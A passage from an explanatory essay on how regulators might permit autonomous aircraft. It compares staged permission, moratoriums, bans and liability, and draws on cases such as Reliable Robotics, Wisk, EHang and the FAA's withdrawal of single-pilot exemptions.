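His condition about adaptability is hard to apply in flight. If bad weather cancels the software's permission to choose a route while the data link is down, nobody has authority over an aircraft that still needs a route. The software therefore needs some fallback authority that never lapses, such as permission to land at the nearest suitable airport.

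### Cargo first, airliners last

Companies and regulators are mostly starting with flights on which a crash would kill few people.

| Use | Who could die in a crash | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Crop-spraying | People on the ground | Pilotless aircraft in service |
| Cargo | People on the ground or in other aircraft | Some pilotless aircraft in service; converted Caravans still in testing |
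| Small passenger aircraft | A few passengers, and people on the ground | Trials in China; test flights in the United States |
| Airliners | Hundreds of passengers, and people on the ground | Two pilots still required |

Pilotless fixed-wing aircraft are spreading quickly in crop-spraying and cargo, according to TRT Haber's *Kendi kendine uçan uçaklar göreve başladı*. CzechCrunch's *Autonomní letectví zažívá boom* predicts that medical deliveries, supplies for remote regions and military logistics will also come before passenger flights. China has not strictly followed this order, since it certified a passenger drone while American companies were still testing freighters.

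Reliable Robotics, a Californian company that automates the Cessna Caravan, plans to remove the pilot in stages. Its first product is an autopilot that works from engine start to landing while a pilot in the cockpit gives it instructions on a touchscreen. Its chief executive, Robert Rose, expects the FAA to certify the autopilot within 18 to 24 months, according to UA.News' *Reliable Robotics raises $115 million, surpasses $1 billion valuation*. The company would then move the pilot to a control station on the ground, which he thinks could take at least three years to certify.

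In November 2023, Reliable flew a Caravan with nobody on board for 12 minutes from the small airport at Hollister, California, supervising it from 50 miles away (DroneXL, 2026). At the much busier Albuquerque airport in 2026, the company used a remote pilot in California but also put a safety pilot back in the cockpit. It plans cargo flights from Albuquerque to Santa Fe and to Durango, Colorado, according to AVweb's *Remotely Piloted Caravan Flies at Albuquerque Sunport*.

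Most of the safety gain may come while a pilot is still aboard. Reliable Robotics says its always-on autopilot will greatly reduce loss of control and flying into the ground, two of the most common causes of fatal accidents. If so, flights with a pilot would already have that protection, and the case for then removing the pilot may depend more on cost, or on keeping the pilot out of danger.

Wisk, another Californian company, has skipped the stage with a pilot aboard and is building a four-seat air taxi overseen by a supervisor on the ground. Its current design first flew in December 2025. Ryan reports in *Second Wisk Gen 6 Aircraft Begins Flight Testing* that a second aircraft followed in May, with the change from hovering to flying on its wings still to come. Tests at Hollister run until early 2028. Wisk does plan to expand in stages in Texas, starting in dedicated areas, then flying set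 routes and then increasing the number of flights.

Wisk belonged to Boeing until 1 December 2026, when Archer, a maker of piloted air taxis, acquired it. AIN's *Archer Completes Acquisition of Boeing’s Wisk, Insitu, and SkyGrid* (2026) reports that Boeing keeps access to Wisk's autonomy technology for its commercial and military aircraft. Technology developed for a small air taxi could therefore end up in an airliner. Reliable has also named large passenger aircraft as a long-term aim, according to The Robot Report.

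### The Collingridge dilemma

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British researcher David Collingridge described a problem in regulating new technology. Early on, people can change a technology cheaply, but they don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, so many people depend on it that changing it is slow and expensive. Collingridge doubted that better forecasting would help, and advised people to choose options they can reverse cheaply and to look hard for signs of error.

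Staged permission lets a regulator learn from a few aircraft before allowing thousands, which appears to follow his advice, but a small fleet produces evidence about rare accidents slowly. Reliable's own cargo airline has six Caravans. If each flew 1,000 hours a year, the airline would need 50 years without a fatal accident to show with 95 percent confidence that its rate was below one per 100,000 hours. A fleet of 200 would need 18 months. Regulators would therefore get useful evidence about rare accidents only once many customers already rely on the aircraft.

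Early stages also leave some dangers untested. Regulators can learn how often the automation needs help from flights with a pilot aboard, but not what happens when a ground station loses contact with ten empty aircraft in a storm. Even after years of cargo flights, they would not know how well the system handles a passenger who falls ill.

Reliable Robotics had commitments for more than 200 systems before the FAA certified any, and it has a contract with the US Air Force. The trials are also meant to supply data for future FAA rules, so the companies seeking the agency's permission help produce the evidence it will use to decide. In Hefei, a state commission is EHang's partner in one of the two airlines that hold operating certificates, so the local government has a stake in the airline's success.

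Regulators can still refuse or withdraw permission. China withheld permission to sell tickets from a company that held every certificate, at a heavy cost to that company. From 1984, the FAA granted exemptions that let one pilot fly certain Cessna Citation business jets designed for two. In September 2026 it decided to end them, which affects roughly 1,250 aircraft, according to Comoglio (2026), in *FAA Rescinds Single-Pilot Exemption for Cessna Citation 500*.

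National Law Review's *FAA Ends Single-Pilot Exemptions for Certain Cessna Citation CE-500 Aircraft* (2026) gives the FAA's reasons for ending the exemptions. A review found incomplete records, improper training and falsified checks. Jets flown under the exemptions also had accidents at about twice the rate of similar Citations certified for one pilot. Both groups flew with one pilot, so the comparison does not show how many accidents a second pilot would have prevented.

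Citation owners can easily go back to using two pilots, because the jets still have a second seat and set of controls, and the owners can hire another pilot. Even so, the accident comparison covered 18 years, and the review began only in 2024. An airline whose aircraft had no cockpit would find it harder to go back. Textron and Merlin are already looking at removing the cockpit from a freighter to make room for cargo, according to CzechCrunch. If airlines had also stopped training pilots, a regulator that found a serious fault might have to choose between grounding the fleet for years and letting it keep flying with the fault.

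Approving autonomous aircraft in stages makes each stage harder to refuse than the last, but refusal becomes nearly impossible only if operators can no longer go back to using pilots. A regulator can prevent that from the start by making each approval expire unless renewed, requiring aircraft to keep a usable cockpit until remote operation has a long track record, and publishing the test for the next stage before the current one begins. These conditions would raise costs and companies would resist them, but they are much easier to impose while only a few aircraft are flying than once there are thousands.

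### Four policies compared

A government could ban pilotless aircraft outright, ban them until they pass a stated test, allow them in stages, or allow them and make companies pay for any harm the aircraft cause.

| Policy | If the software is worse than pilots | If it is better | Evidence gained | Changing course later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibition | Causes no deaths | Avoidable deaths continue | Only from simulators and other countries | Simple in law, but local expertise may be gone |
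| Moratorium | Causes few deaths, unless the test is too weak | Avoidable deaths continue until it passes | Depends on what testing is still allowed | Easy, because little depends on the software yet |
| Staged permission | Deaths are limited at first by the small fleet | Benefits come slowly | Direct experience, but little on rare accidents | Harder at each stage |
| Permission with liability | Many people could die before companies stop | Benefits come soonest | Plentiful, but mostly in companies' hands | Hardest |

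Banning autonomous aircraft protects people best against bad software, but it would also stop crop-spraying drones that keep pilots out of danger. A ban makes the most sense if the objection to these aircraft would remain however safe they proved to be. For airliners, a moratorium offers the same protection today and gives manufacturers a goal to work toward.

A moratorium needs a test that manufacturers can pass while it is in force. If a regulator demanded 17 million pilotless airline flights without a fatal accident but allowed no pilotless flights, the moratorium would in effect be a permanent ban. The regulator could instead ask for results from software that runs on piloted flights without controlling the aircraft, followed by trials in which the software flies and two pilots can take over. EASA's pause on smaller crews is close to this policy, but its requirement of a "proven safety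 benefit" is too vague for a manufacturer to know when it has done enough.

Making companies liable for crashes is a useful addition to any kind of permission to fly, but a poor substitute for it. Supporters of liability argue that companies know their software better than any regulator and will be careful if crashes cost them money. This works less well for rare disasters, because a company can profit for years before its first crash and may then be unable to pay. Boeing agreed to pay roughly $1.3 million per victim over the 737 MAX. At that rate, a crash that killed 180 people would cost $234 million, while EHang had $137 million in cash and investments in June 2026. Compulsory insurance would cover the families, but insurers would then decide who could fly, with no more accident data than the regulator has.

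Staged permission is the best of the four for crop-spraying and for freight over empty country, where a mistake would kill few people and the flights would produce evidence that nobody can get any other way. It is a weaker choice for airliners, since one early mistake could kill hundreds. A regulator could sensibly use stages for the small aircraft and a moratorium for the large ones, provided it wrote the airliner test before the companies flying the small aircraft had grown powerful enough to influence it.
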